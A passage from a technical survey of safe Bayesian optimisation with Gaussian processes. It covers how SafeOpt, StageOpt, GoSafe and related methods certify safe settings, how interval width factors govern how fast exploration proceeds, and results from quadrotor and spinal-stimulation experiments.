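0 ≤ lₙ(z, i) − L · d(z, x) ≤ f(z, i) − L · d(z, x) ≤ f(x, i),

and the conclusion is the same. The safe set always contains the seed set, so the learner never runs out of permitted trials.

| Step in the proof | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|
| The seed settings are safe | The engineer's prior knowledge is correct |
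| lₙ(x, i) ≤ f(x, i) for all x, i and n | The kernel, the norm bound B and the noise condition are correct |
| f(z, i) − L · d(z, x) ≤ f(x, i) | L is large enough |
| One function f describes every round | The system does not change between trials |

The assumption in the last row is easy to overlook, but it can fail. If a patient recovers or a motor wears out, a certificate based on an old reading may no longer be valid. The proof does not depend on how the learner chooses among the permitted settings, which affects only how fast it finds good ones.

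### Choosing a trial inside the safe set

Safe-UCB tries the permitted setting with the highest upper bound on performance. Sui and colleagues tested it on random functions over a 50 × 50 grid of settings. It sometimes got stuck at a local optimum because settings near the edge of the safe set tended to have low values, so it did not try them. Without readings there, the safe set could not grow towards better settings. The learner in Schreiter (2015), *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes*, instead picks the most uncertain setting in the safe set. Berkenkamp and colleagues object that this wastes trials on regions that matter neither for performance nor for expanding the safe set.

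SafeOpt restricts the choice to two kinds of setting. A maximiser is a permitted setting that could still be the best one, because its upper bound on performance is at least as high as the best lower bound anywhere in the safe set. An expander is a permitted setting that could enlarge the safe set. In the version of Berkenkamp and colleagues for several margins, x is an expander if there is an uncertified setting x′ and a margin i with

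uₙ(x, i) − L · d(x, x′) > 0,

so that a reading as good as the upper bound would count in favour of x′. Among all maximisers and expanders, the learner tries the one with the widest interval for any output.

In this example, six settings numbered 1 to 6 lie in a row, one unit apart, and L = 1. Before this round the learner had certified settings 2, 3 and 4. The table gives its current intervals.

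| Setting | Performance | Margin 1 | Margin 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 1.2 to 1.8 | 0.4 to 1.3 |
| 3 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 1.4 to 1.8 | 1.0 to 1.4 |
| 4 | 1.0 to 2.4 | 1.1 to 1.9 | 1.3 to 1.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 to 3.1 | −0.2 to 2.6 | 0.3 to 2.7 |

The learner first updates the safe set. Setting 5 is one unit from setting 4, whose lower bounds of 1.1 and 1.3 both exceed 1, so setting 5 qualifies. The direct rule would have rejected it because of the −0.2. Setting 1 does not qualify. Setting 2's lower bound of 1.2 is high enough to certify it on margin 1, but no certified setting has a high enough lower bound on margin 2. Setting 6 is two units from setting 4 and fails on both margins.

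The maximisers are settings 4 and 5. The best lower bound on performance is 1.0, at setting 4, and the upper bounds at settings 2 and 3 are below this. The expanders are settings 2 and 5. Margin 2 could be as high as 1.3 at setting 2, which would support setting 1, and setting 5 could support setting 6. Setting 3 is neither a maximiser nor an expander, so the learner does not consider it.

For the remaining three settings, the widest interval has width 0.9 at setting 2, 1.4 at setting 4 and 2.8 at setting 5. The learner runs the machine at setting 5, reads all three outputs and recomputes every interval.

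Sui and colleagues also tested SafeOpt on recorded data, where the assumptions hold at best approximately. One data set contained film ratings, and the other recorded how the muscles of rats with spinal cord injuries responded to 126 electrode configurations. SafeOpt explored a large part of the settings it could reach and only very rarely picked one below the safety threshold. An ordinary optimiser without the safety rule quickly violated the threshold.

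### Several margins on a real quadrotor

To extend SafeOpt to several margins, Berkenkamp and colleagues need an interval theorem for f(x, i), with the output's number as an extra input. If the norm of this function is at most B and the noise is sub-Gaussian with constant R, they state that with probability at least 1 − δ the intervals hold for all settings, outputs and rounds with

β = B + 4R√(γ + 1 + log(1/δ)).

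Here γ is the information gain, including the factor of one half, from all earlier readings, with q + 1 readings per round. B has to cover performance as well as the margins, although a wrong performance interval could lead only to a poor choice, not an unsafe one.

The noise term in Berkenkamp and colleagues' formula has the factor 4R. The one derived earlier has R/√λ, which equals 1 for their ridge parameter, λ = R². In the running example, 4R is 0.4, which gives β = 2.45 instead of the derived 4.54. The smaller value is not valid in general. If the true function is zero, B is close to zero and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1, the interval at a setting measured once misses the truth about a third of the time, although δ is set to allow at most a tenth. A factor proportional to R suits a regression with λ close to 1. Implementations of the algorithm should use R/√λ.

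The flight experiments used a constant factor instead of the formula, which Berkenkamp and colleagues consider too conservative for practice. They describe the constant as roughly bounding the risk per round instead of over the whole run, and they set it to 2 for a linear controller. A small commercial quadrotor had to move one metre sideways within five seconds, and the learner tuned two gains over a range that included values certain to cause crashes. The learner started from a stable but sluggish controller. In 30 flights it mapped the safe region, found a fast and smooth controller, and never fell below the safety threshold. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), by the same researchers, had earlier reported the first use of SafeOpt on a real robot.

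An experiment with a nonlinear quadrotor controller shows why the margins need to be separate. The controller has two parameters, a time constant and a damping ratio, and its performance was measured by tracking error. When the only safety condition was a minimum performance, the algorithm certified time constants as low as 0.3. Such low values track well but amplify sensor noise, and the quadrotor crashed. This could have happened even if the intervals were correct, because the margin was based on tracking error and did not capture the danger from amplified noise. Berkenkamp and colleagues then added a second margin, 0.5 rad/s minus the highest angular velocity during the flight. With this margin, the algorithm stopped before reaching the dangerous settings and improved performance by raising the damping ratio.

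In a further test, the quadrotor flew a circle with a radius of one metre at 1 m/s, with limits of 0.2 m on tracking error and 0.5 rad/s on angular velocity. The learner then added speed as an input to the kernel, so that flights at one speed were evidence about nearby speeds. This let it raise the speed in safe steps to 1.8 m/s, beyond which no controller kept the tracking error within its limit.

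### Expanding first and optimising later

SafeOpt compares the widths of intervals for different outputs, which may have different units. If performance is a gripping force and a margin is a temperature, the choice of units can decide which setting the learner tries. Rescaling the outputs is one remedy. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018) propose another, the StageOpt algorithm, in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. StageOpt first tries only expanders, until all their margins are known to within a tolerance, and then optimises performance inside the safe set it has found. In the example with six settings, StageOpt would not consider setting 4 yet, because it cannot enlarge the safe set.

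In simulations on a grid of 25 × 25 settings, StageOpt enlarged the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and reached good settings sooner. Separating expansion of the safe set from optimization is a disadvantage when trials are scarce, because the learner may use many of them to map safe regions where performance is poor.

StageOpt also defines expanders more strictly. An expander must be able to support an uncertified setting on every margin, whereas Berkenkamp and colleagues require only one. With several margins, the strict definition can stop the expansion too early. Suppose two certified settings lie one unit to the left and right of an uncertified one, with L = 1. On the left, margin 1 is between 0.5 and 2.5 and margin 2 is between 0.2 and 0.9. On the right, the two intervals are swapped. If the higher margin on each side is actually 1.5, measuring both settings would certify the middle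 one, because each side would support one margin. But neither side can support both margins, so StageOpt counts neither as an expander and may never measure them. The weaker definition avoids this by counting both as expanders.

Sui and colleagues used StageOpt to choose electrode patterns for spinal cord stimulation in a patient with tetraplegia, in 564 trials across ten weeks. The algorithm tried no unsafe pattern. After 300 to 400 trials, the physicians were confident that it had found the whole safe region, and after about 400 its patterns clearly outperformed the physicians' best choice. These results come from a single patient, and the analysis assumes that the patient's response to stimulation did not change during the ten weeks.

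### The reachable safe set

Even a perfect choice of trials cannot certify every safe setting. To describe what a learner can hope for, suppose it knows every margin on a set S to within a tolerance ε. The Lipschitz rule then lets it add the settings in

R(S) = S ∪ {x : for every margin i, some z in S has f(z, i) − ε − L · d(z, x) ≥ 0}.

After measuring the new settings, the learner can apply the rule again, and so on. The reachable safe set is everything that this process adds, starting from the seed set. SafeOpt and its extension are guaranteed to find a setting within ε of the best performance in the reachable safe set after a finite number of trials, which depends on β and γ. Berkenkamp and colleagues show that the direct rule is also safe, but say that full exploration is difficult to prove for it.

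An unsafe gap blocks this process completely, however narrow it is. Let z be a certified setting and x a safe setting on the other side of the gap, so that the straight line from z to x passes through a setting v where some margin i is negative. By the Lipschitz condition,

f(z, i) ≤ f(v, i) + L · d(z, v) < L · d(z, v) ≤ L · d(z, x).

So f(z, i) − L · d(z, x) is negative even if the learner knows f(z, i) exactly, and z cannot certify x. With two or more parameters, a chain of safe settings may lead around an unsafe region, but not if that region separates x from the seed set.

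Sui and colleagues write in the SafeOpt paper that no algorithm that learns f only up to ε can certify settings outside the reachable set. This is true of algorithms that are given only L. Membership in an RKHS provides more information. With a very smooth kernel, precise readings on one side of a gap carry some information about f on the other side, so the direct rule could in principle certify a setting across the gap. With noisy readings, that information fades quickly with distance. In the running example, the interval from a single reading is useless half a unit away.

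### Getting across a gap

Separate safe regions occur in practice, for example among the gains of linear feedback controllers, and the best setting may lie in a region without a seed. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) reaches such regions by monitoring each trial and taking over before anything breaks, which is possible because a robot does not usually fail immediately.

GoSafe keeps a safe set of pairs, each consisting of a controller and a starting state. A pair is safe if running that controller from that state never violates a constraint, so its margin is the smallest value of the constraint along the run. The algorithm first runs ordinary SafeOpt from the usual starting state. When this yields nothing new, it also explores other starting states and learns which controllers can take over from which states. Finally, it tries controllers it has not certified. It switches to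 a certified backup controller if the state reaches the border of the region where it has one. If the run ends without a switch, the new pair joins the safe set, even if it is far from the others.

Besides intervals, this method requires the learner to measure the full state quickly enough to switch to the backup controller in time, and to be able to start the system from different states. The same controller must produce the same trajectory from the same state, because the method certifies a controller as safe from that state after a single successful run. To guarantee finding the global optimum, Baumann and colleagues must also assume that the best controller's trajectory stays inside the region of states that the learner can safely cover. Otherwise the backup controller interrupts it every time. The method does not help where harm is immediate, as with a painful electrical stimulus.

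Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, an upright pole on a rotating arm, with two gains to tune. SafeOpt explored the initial region for 20 trials. GoSafe then used 100 trials to learn backup controllers and later found a second safe region with a slightly better optimum. It interrupted most of the trials in the global search, but the pole never dropped. A method that allows failures during its search found a similar optimum in two runs, one with 10 failures in 28 trials and the other with 7 in 18. It used a longer length scale than GoSafe, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of requiring safety. The experiment used a constant width factor of √3, well below what a proof would require.

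A correlated source task, such as a simulator, gives the learner another way to cross a gap. The learner measures the source on the far side, and the joint kernel turns those readings into a lower bound for the machine. In the earlier noise-free example with a correlation of 0.9, any simulator margin above 0.5 certifies the setting, regardless of its distance from the seed set. Berkenkamp and colleagues plot a similar case in which six readings under one operating condition certify settings under a condition the learner has never seen.

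Here the extra assumptions are the correlation and the joint norm bound. Readings on the near side of the gap can reveal a difference between simulator and machine there, but the learner cannot check the far side before the first trial. For example, a simulator that leaves out a vibration at high gains would mislead the learner in the region where it relies on the simulator. GoSafe at least has a backup controller if the new region turns out to be unsafe. When the system allows it, combining the two seems sensible, using the source task to suggest where to look and the backup controller to protect the first trial.

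### A separate risk for each trial

Sometimes the aim is an accurate model of all outputs, such as several engine measurements, rather than one best setting. In *Safe Active Learning for Multi-Output Gaussian Processes*, Li, Rakitsch and Zimmer (2022) choose each trial to be as informative as possible. Their model uses a sum of separable kernels. The learner may read one output at a time. Among the settings that pass a safety test, it picks the setting and output with the largest posterior variance. They report better convergence than with competing methods on simulated data and an engineering data set.

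The safety test differs from the rules above in two ways. First, the safety value has its own single-output Gaussian process, outside the multi-output model. Correlations between the outputs therefore make the multi-output model more accurate but do not help to certify settings as safe, and a wrong correlation cannot cause an unsafe trial. Second, the test is Bayesian and applies to each trial separately. A setting passes if the posterior probability that it is safe exceeds 1 − δ.

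In the running example with δ = 0.1, this test permits settings up to 0.68 from the measured one, compared with 0.19 for the direct rule with β = 4.54. Part of the difference arises because the test allows a 10 per cent risk at each trial, and these risks accumulate. If the Gaussian process model is correct, a hundred trials may include up to ten unsafe ones on average. To keep the total risk at 10 per cent over a hundred trials, the learner can set δ = 0.001, which still permits settings up to 0.30 away. The risks can be added even though the learner chooses its trials from the data, because the posterior probability already takes all the data into account.

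The rest of the difference comes from treating the function as random, so the 10 per cent is not a guarantee for any particular machine. Li and colleagues also estimate the kernel parameters and noise level from the data during learning, so the prior depends on a few early readings.

### When the outputs are the system's next state

In all the methods so far, one trial is one setting, and the interval for a margin covers the entire run. A learner can instead model the dynamics, where the input is the current state and control action and the outputs are the coordinates of the next state. A single interval then covers only one time step. The state after the first step is known only approximately, so the learner must allow for every state in the first interval when it predicts the second step. Suppose the error in one step is at most 0.05 and the true dynamics stretch distances by a factor of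 at most a. If the error bound after t steps is r, the bound after the next step is ar + 0.05. After ten steps the bound is 0.22 for a = 0.8 but 1.30 for a = 1.2, which may be too wide to show that the system avoids an obstacle. A bound on the whole error vector is useful because an error in one coordinate affects all coordinates at the next step. The probability of failure does not increase with the number of steps, because the intervals hold for all states at once. A plan counts as safe only if every state in the predicted sets of states satisfies the constraints and the last set lies in a region where a known controller can keep the system safe.

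## How interval width governs the speed of exploration

The half-width βσ(x) determines how far from its data a learner may explore. The posterior standard deviation σ(x) falls as readings accumulate near x. The multiplier β depends on the assumptions and, for random noise, rises with every reading. The safe set grows quickly only if σ falls much faster than β rises.

### Three width factors for one reading

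In the running example, the learner has measured a margin of 1 at x = 0, with λ = 0.01. The estimate μ(x) and σ(x) do not depend on β. The table shows how far from x = 0 the direct rule, μ(x) ≥ βσ(x), permits a trial for different values of β.

| Width factor β | Basis | Half-width at x = 0.5 | Certified reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.54 | Theorem for sub-Gaussian noise, δ = 0.1 | 2.17 | 0.19 |
| 2 | Common rule of thumb | 0.96 | 0.46 |
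| 1.50 | Worst case for errors of at most 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.59 |

The theorems for random and bounded noise guarantee the intervals with factors 4.54 and 1.50, respectively. No theorem gives the factor 2, which does not depend on B, R or δ. It happens to be large enough here because it exceeds 1.50. But the learner would still use 2 if the function's norm could be as large as 3, and then the margin at 0.46 could be −0.44 despite the reading of 1 at x = 0.

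A fixed factor also fails if the learner continues for long enough. If the learner keeps repeating one setting under Gaussian noise, the error of its estimate divided by σ behaves like a random walk divided by the square root of its number of steps. With probability one, this ratio eventually exceeds any fixed number, so a factor that is valid in all rounds must grow, although very slow growth is enough for a single setting.

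When there are several margins, the smallest one limits how fast the learner can explore. Suppose the learner measures 1 for one margin and 0.5 for another at x = 0, and splits δ between them, which raises β to 4.76. The first margin alone would allow trials up to 0.18 away, but the second allows them only up to 0.03 away. With the bounded-noise interval, the second margin would allow trials up to 0.26 away. Wide intervals therefore slow exploration most where a margin is already small, which is usually at the edge of the safe region.

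### When exploration stops at the seed

Repeating the seed trial hardly extends the reach, because σ(x) cannot fall below √(1 − k(x, 0)²) however often the learner measures x = 0, while β keeps rising. If every reading is 1, the reach goes from 0.19 after one reading to 0.20 after four, and returns to 0.19 after a hundred. The learner has to move outwards instead. If its second trial is at 0.19 and the reading there is 0.98, β becomes 4.81 and the reach extends to just under 0.40. With the factor 2, the learner could have gone further than that after a single trial.

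If the learner can change the setting only in steps of 0.25, as with a controller whose gain has fixed increments, it can never reach the nearest untested setting. With λ held at 0.01, the learner never leaves its starting setting, even though the margin at the neighbouring setting may be close to 1.

A different ridge parameter solves this problem. With λ = 0.1, three readings of 1 at the seed extend the reach to 0.35, because R/√λ is smaller and the repeated readings make up for the stronger smoothing. But no choice of λ would allow steps of 0.7, because the width factor for random noise is always larger than B, and even with β = B = 1.5 and no noise, the direct rule reaches only 0.61. If the learner knew that the margin at x = 0 was exactly 1, the norm bound would permit trials up to 0.77 away. The direct rule falls short because its β is not reduced to account for the part of the permitted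 norm that the function needs to reach the value 1.

### How many trials full exploration takes

We can bound the number of trials by comparing two quantities, the uncertainty that the learner needs to remove and the total uncertainty that its trials can encounter. The determinant of I + Kₙ/λ supplies the second. A reading at xₜ multiplies it by 1 + σ²ₜ₋₁(xₜ)/λ, where σₜ₋₁ is the posterior standard deviation just before the trial. Taking logarithms and adding up gives

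Σₜ log(1 + σ²ₜ₋₁(xₜ)/λ) = log det(I + Kₙ/λ) ≤ γₙ,

where γₙ is the largest value that any n settings can produce. If k(x, x) = 1, no variance exceeds 1, and because the logarithm is concave, each term is at least σ²ₜ₋₁(xₜ) log(1 + 1/λ). Therefore

Σₜ σ²ₜ₋₁(xₜ) ≤ γₙ / log(1 + 1/λ).

So the variances at the chosen settings have a limited sum. A learner cannot keep finding settings about which it is very uncertain.

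Now suppose the learner uses the Lipschitz rule, intersects its intervals over rounds, and always measures the expander with the widest interval. It stops when no expander's interval is wider than ε, and the safe set then contains the whole reachable safe set for tolerance ε. To see why, take a certified setting z that could support a new setting if the learner knew the margin at z to within ε. Then z is an expander, so its interval is at most ε wide, and the rule has already certified the new setting. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) defines expanders with the function's norm times a kernel distance, so it needs no separate Lipschitz constant.

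It remains to count the trials. In each one, the widest interval was wider than ε, so 2βσ was greater than ε and σ² was greater than ε²/(4β²). Since the variances have a limited sum, the number of trials N satisfies

N ≤ 4β_N² γ_N / (ε² log(1 + 1/λ)).

The factor 1/ε² arises because halving an error by averaging out noise takes four times as many readings. β enters squared because doubling it means σ must be halved to keep the same interval width, which also takes four times as many readings. γ measures how many separate features of the function can be distinguished from noise with n readings, and the learner may have to average over each of them. With several margins and a separate regression for each, we can assign every trial to the margin with the widest interval, so the bound is multiplied by the number of margins. The same argument covers trials at maximisers if we treat performance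 as one more output.

With λ = 0.01, β = 5, γ = 20 and ε = 0.2, the bound is about 10,800 trials. Halving β to 2.5 reduces it to about 2,700. These are worst cases, and a learner may finish much sooner, so the formula is more useful for comparing methods than for planning an experiment.

A learner can replace γ in its width factor with the log-determinant of the settings it actually chose. *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization* (Iwazaki, 2025) describes two extreme cases. If all n trials are at one setting, the log-determinant is only log(1 + n/λ), which is 9.2 for a hundred trials with λ = 0.01. If the learner always measures the most uncertain setting, the log-determinant is at least 63 per cent of γ. An ordinary optimiser soon concentrates its trials near the best setting, and in Iwazaki's one-dimensional simulation its log-determinant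 grew almost as slowly as in the first case. A safe learner that is expanding its safe set seeks out uncertain settings, so it is closer to the second case.

### How fast the information gain grows

How fast γ grows depends on the smoothness of the functions and on the number of parameters, d. Janz, Akhavan and Tsybakov (2026), in *Maximum effective dimension and information gain*, determined the rate up to constant factors for the two most common types of kernel. For the squared exponential kernel, γ grows as (log n)^(d+1)/(log log n)^d. For a Matérn kernel with smoothness parameter ν, it grows as n^(d/(2ν+d)). The functions in a Matérn kernel's space have limited smoothness, which increases with ν.

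The Matérn exponent comes from balancing two terms. A grid with about M settings along each axis has about M^d settings in total. A function in the RKHS with norm 1 that is zero on the whole grid is at most of order M^(−ν) elsewhere. So n readings can determine about M^d grid values, plus a remainder of order nM^(−2ν) for everything the grid misses. The two terms are equal when M = n^(1/(2ν+d)), which makes M^d equal to n^(d/(2ν+d)). Strictly, this argument bounds the effective dimension, a soft count of the kernel matrix's eigenvalues that exceed the noise level. Janz and colleagues then use an integral to convert this bound into one on γ.

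They also prove matching lower bounds, so the rates cannot be improved. Earlier bounds for Matérn kernels either had an extra logarithmic factor or required the kernel's eigenfunctions to have a common upper limit. Janz and colleagues know of no proof that this condition holds for either type of kernel.

The advantage of a logarithmic rate over a power of n appears only after many trials. With two parameters, going from 100 to 10,000 trials multiplies the squared exponential rate by 3.8 and the Matérn rate with ν = 5/2 by 3.7. Going from 10,000 to 100 million multiplies them by 4.6 and 13.9. These figures leave out the unknown constants, so they are only a rough guide, but they suggest that choosing the smoother kernel for its better rate brings little benefit at the scale of most tuning experiments.

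The number of parameters matters more. With ν = 5/2 and five parameters, γ grows as √n. Suppose one setting receives a fixed share of the trials, and the learner spreads the others widely enough for its log-determinant to grow as fast as γ. A hundred times as many trials then reduce σ at that setting to a tenth. But β contains √γ, which grows as the fourth root of n, so β becomes about 3.2 times as large and the half-width shrinks only by a factor of about 3.2. A tenfold reduction in the half-width takes ten thousand times as many trials.

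In this case, the bound on the number of trials no longer shows that exploration finishes when ε is small, because its right-hand side contains β²γ, which grows like γ² and hence like n, the number of trials. With ν = 5/2 and two parameters the bound still works, but halving ε multiplies the permitted number of trials by about 25. If β did not grow with γ, the multiplier would be 7.

### Whether β must grow with √γ

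The width factor includes √γ because the learner can choose settings in response to its readings. If the settings were fixed in advance, logarithmic growth would be enough. Vakili, Scarlett and Javidi (2021) asked in *Open Problem* whether the √γ is necessary. They expected that a term growing logarithmically with n, with the number of parameters as a factor, could replace it. Such a replacement would also have shown that standard optimisers perform well in cases where the existing theory gives no useful guarantee.

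Lattimore gave the first answer in 2023, in *A Lower Bound for Linear and Kernel Regression with Adaptive Covariates*. He proved that the existing bound cannot be improved in general when data arrive continuously instead of one reading at a time. For separate readings he had only experiments, which suggested the same. Hu and Simchi-Levi list two other gaps between his result and the original question. The direction in which the error was large did not correspond to the value of the function at any setting, and the domain grew with n.

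Their own construction, which uses the sum of a linear kernel and a periodic kernel, closes these gaps. A setting is a pair (a, b), where a lies between −1 and 1 and b is a position on a circle, so the regression fits a straight line in a plus a periodic function of b. The true function is −Ba.

The sampling rule fixes all the values of b in advance. It visits a set of equally spaced positions on the circle 20 times in the same order, with any leftover trials at b = 0. Only a depends on the data. Before each trial, the rule takes a weighted sum of the errors in earlier readings, with more influence from nearby positions, and sets a to a small negative multiple of it. (The rule can compute these errors because it is built around the known true function.)

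This biases the estimated slope. To separate the line from the periodic part, the regression compares each new reading with earlier ones at similar values of b. The difference contains the earlier errors with a minus sign. Since the rule has chosen a in proportion to the same quantity, the regression treats noise as a relationship between a and the readings and adjusts the slope to fit it. Each adjustment is tiny, but they tend to have the same sign, so they accumulate.

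With probability at least 6/11, the error at the corner (1, 0) is at least a constant times B + (R/√λ)√γ posterior standard deviations. This matches the existing upper bound except for the constant. So for this kernel and enough trials, the smallest width factor that works for every sampling rule grows like √γ. Even a data-dependent factor β with the required coverage must be equally large on this example with probability at least 6/11 − δ.

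The result has limits that matter for safe exploration. The sampling rule steers the estimate of the kernel's linear part. Matérn and squared exponential kernels have no linear part, so the question is still open for them. The theorem also covers only intervals centred on the posterior mean, so it does not rule out a better estimator. Finally, a safe learner does not choose settings in order to make its own estimates wrong, so a safety proof for one particular selection rule might permit narrower intervals, but the engineer would have to redo the proof whenever the rule changed.

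Hu and Simchi-Levi also mention a partial remedy from 2023, in which Whitehouse and colleagues use a larger ridge parameter λ when more trials are planned. For an ordinary optimiser with a Matérn kernel, the average loss per trial then goes to zero even where the usual analysis with a fixed λ gives no useful bound. The same adjustment restores a finite bound on the number of trials in the count above, although the stronger smoothing increases σ near the data.

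### Narrower intervals from the same readings

β can be made smaller even if its growth rate cannot be improved in general. *Tighter Confidence Bounds for Sequential Kernel Regression* (Flynn and Reeb, 2024) gives intervals that are always narrower than those of the standard theorem under the same assumptions, including a learner that reacts to its data.

They start from a limit on the total noise. With c > 0 fixed before the first trial, the following holds in all rounds at once with probability at least 1 − δ:

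Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² ≤ yᵀ(I + cKₙ/R²)⁻¹y + R² log det(I + cKₙ/R²) + 2R² log(1/δ).

Like the proof of the standard theorem, this proof uses a supermartingale, but it averages over guesses for the readings. The first term on the right is small when a smooth function fits the readings well. The interval at x runs from the smallest to the largest value of f(x) among functions that satisfy this limit and have norm at most B. Finding these endpoints is the same kind of optimisation problem as for bounded noise, and its dual is again a Gaussian process interval with a ridge parameter that the learner can choose freely.

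In the running example with c = 1, the right-hand side is 0.102, so the true margin at x = 0 is within 0.32 of the reading, which makes it at least 0.68. A function with the value 0.68 at x = 0 and norm at most 1.5 cannot be negative within a distance of 0.48 from x = 0. This distance is slightly larger than the rule of thumb permits, but it has the full 90 per cent guarantee. The standard theorem gives a distance of 0.19 from the same reading and assumptions.

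Part of this improvement needs no optimisation. If the ridge parameter is R²/c, the terms that contain the readings cancel, and the width factor becomes

β = √(B² + (R²/λ)(2 log(1/δ) + log det(I + Kₙ/λ))).

The standard formula adds B to the square root of the noise term, whereas this one adds B² to the noise term and then takes the square root. In the running example, this reduces β from 4.54 to 3.39 and gives a reach of 0.27, so the learner can leave the seed when settings are 0.25 apart. The rest of the improvement comes from choosing the ridge parameter λ. With λ = 0.1 in the regression and c still 1, β is 1.54 and the reach is 0.48. The learner can choose a different λ for each setting after seeing the readings, because all these intervals follow from the same event.

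Flynn and Reeb tested their intervals in an ordinary optimiser with three parameters, 1,000 rounds and 100 random candidate settings per round. They measured cumulative regret, the total shortfall compared with always choosing the best candidate. For a squared exponential kernel with length scale 0.5, the regret was 32 when the optimiser took the best of five ridge parameters, and 137 and 314 with two versions of the standard interval. Using five ridge parameters took a little under five times as long as using one. Solving the full optimisation problem took more than 15 seconds per round after 200 rounds, while every other method took less than 0.02 seconds.

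The experiments had no safety constraint and gave the optimiser the correct B and R. A loose R made little difference, but a loose B could noticeably harm performance. I would still use these intervals as the default for safe exploration with random noise. They need no new assumption, take only a few extra regressions, and more than double the distance the learner can certify in the running example. The log-determinant remains in the formula, though, so β grows at the same rate as before.

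### Trials that tell the learner more

A learner can also expand the safe set faster with the intervals it already has by choosing its trials well. In the running example, suppose it wants to certify x = 0.5, where σ is 0.48. It is permitted to sample at both x = 0 and x = 0.19, the edge of the safe set. A second reading at 0 reduces σ at 0.5 only to 0.47, but a reading at 0.19 reduces it to 0.25.

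Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, turn this into a selection rule. For a certified setting x and an uncertified setting z, they calculate the mutual information between a reading at x and whether the margin at z is at least zero. The learner finds the pair with the highest mutual information and measures at its x. It does not use a trial to learn about a z where the sign of the margin is already nearly certain, even if the exact value is still unknown.

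Bottero and colleagues' rule differs most from choosing the largest variance when noise varies between settings. A setting may be very uncertain just because its readings are noisy, in which case another reading there would reveal little, and their rule accounts for this. It also works on a continuous range of settings and needs no Lipschitz constant, which is hard to choose in practice. They prove that the learner eventually certifies the largest region it can safely reach, and they report better data efficiency than existing methods. The safety test still uses the standard interval with γ in its width factor, so a better selection rule does not make an individual certificate easier to obtain.

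Often the learner does not need the whole reachable set. StageOpt runs trials at the boundary until it knows the boundary to within ε, even if the best setting is already certified and these trials serve no purpose. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) proposed GoOSE, an algorithm that expands the safe set only when the goal requires it.

GoOSE maintains two sets. The pessimistic set contains the settings that the lower bounds certify as safe. The optimistic set contains those that would be reachable if every margin equalled its upper bound minus a tolerance ε. An ordinary optimiser that doesn't account for safety proposes the most promising setting in the optimistic set. If that setting is also in the pessimistic set, the learner tries it. Otherwise the learner measures certified settings that are informative about the proposal, skipping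 those whose margin is already known to within ε. Eventually either the proposal enters the pessimistic set, and the learner tries it, or it leaves the optimistic set, and the optimiser proposes another setting.

In the worst case GoOSE explores as much as its predecessors and has a comparable guarantee, but in experiments by Turchetta and colleagues it needed far fewer trials. The savings depend on the optimiser's proposals, because an optimiser with a poor model of performance can direct the learner towards one unpromising region after another. GoOSE also treats measuring safety and measuring performance as separate queries, but on a machine where each trial returns every output, the trials made for safety also improve the performance estimate.

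### Planning a phase of trials in advance

The remaining approach removes √γ from the width factor by limiting how the learner reacts to its data. The learner divides the experiment into phases and fixes all the settings for each phase before that phase begins. At the end of each phase, it computes intervals from that phase's readings alone. The settings do not depend on the noise in those readings, so the narrower interval for fixed settings applies. Vakili and colleagues mention this use of the interval for ordinary optimisation, where the learner must restart the regression in every phase.

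The condition only rules out dependence on noise within the same phase, so a safe learner can satisfy it even though its safe set depends on past data. Suppose the learner freezes the safe set at the start of a phase and selects all the phase's settings from it. Given everything that happened earlier, those settings are fixed, and the new errors still have mean zero. The interval theorem therefore holds given any possible past, and so it also holds overall. The safety proof still works too, because every trial is in a set that earlier intervals certified.

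Since σ does not depend on the readings, the learner can plan the phase by simulating it in advance, each time picking the setting with the largest remaining σ in the frozen safe set. It can also keep its old certificates by intersecting the intervals of different phases, even though it must discard the old readings from the regression.

The costs are considerable when trials are few. The safe set cannot grow during a phase, so reaching a distant setting takes at least as many phases as there are expansion steps. The learner must also divide δ among phases and settings. With P phases and M candidate settings, the width factor is

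β = B + (R/√λ)√(2 log(2MP/δ)),

which is 5.79 in the running example with 100 settings and 5 phases. That is larger than the 4.54 of the standard interval after one reading. The phased interval has the smaller β only once the log-determinant exceeds 2 log(2MP), which is 13.8 here. With λ = 0.01, three readings at settings far apart from one another are enough to reach this value, but so many readings at a single setting would take about 10,000 trials. And since each phase starts without the earlier readings, its σ is larger, so the actual break-even point comes later.

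Completing each phase also conflicts with caution in practice, because an engineer who sees a worryingly low reading mid-phase will want to stop. The decision to stop then depends on the noise, so the interval for fixed settings no longer applies to the shortened phase. The learner can split δ in advance between the phased interval and a standard one that is valid whenever the learner stops, then use only the standard interval after an interruption.

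Another way to separate the choice of settings from the intervals is to split every reading in two. Takeno, Iwazaki and Takeuchi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for UCB-Style Gaussian Process Bandits via Data Thinning*, do this for ordinary optimisation with Gaussian noise. For a reading y with noise variance R², the learner can draw an artificial error z with the same variance and form y + z and y − z. The errors in these two numbers are independent, each with variance 2R². The learner uses one number to choose settings and the other to compute the intervals, which can then be as narrow as if the settings had been fixed in advance.

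For a safe learner this separation is incomplete. The intervals determine the safe set, which limits the next choice, so the noise in the second number still affects the settings. Freezing the safe set for a phase would solve this, and the learner could still use the first number to choose settings during that phase. The method would still require Gaussian noise of known variance, a much stronger assumption than the sub-Gaussian condition, and each of the two numbers is noisier than the original reading.

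## When the norm bound or the correlations are unknown

All the intervals so far take the kernel, the norm bound B and, for several outputs, the output matrix M as given. An engineer has to choose them before the first trial, when only the seed settings are known to be safe. If any of these choices is wrong, the lower bound at some setting can be positive while the true margin is negative. The induction proof of safety then no longer holds, and the learner may run the machine at that setting.

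### Whether the function lies in the space

Tokmak and colleagues regard membership in the RKHS as a mild assumption because, for many kernels, functions in the space can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely. Fiedler and colleagues reply that membership is a much stronger condition than approximation. A function close to the true margin may have a very large norm, and if the margin itself lies outside the space, no value of B is correct.

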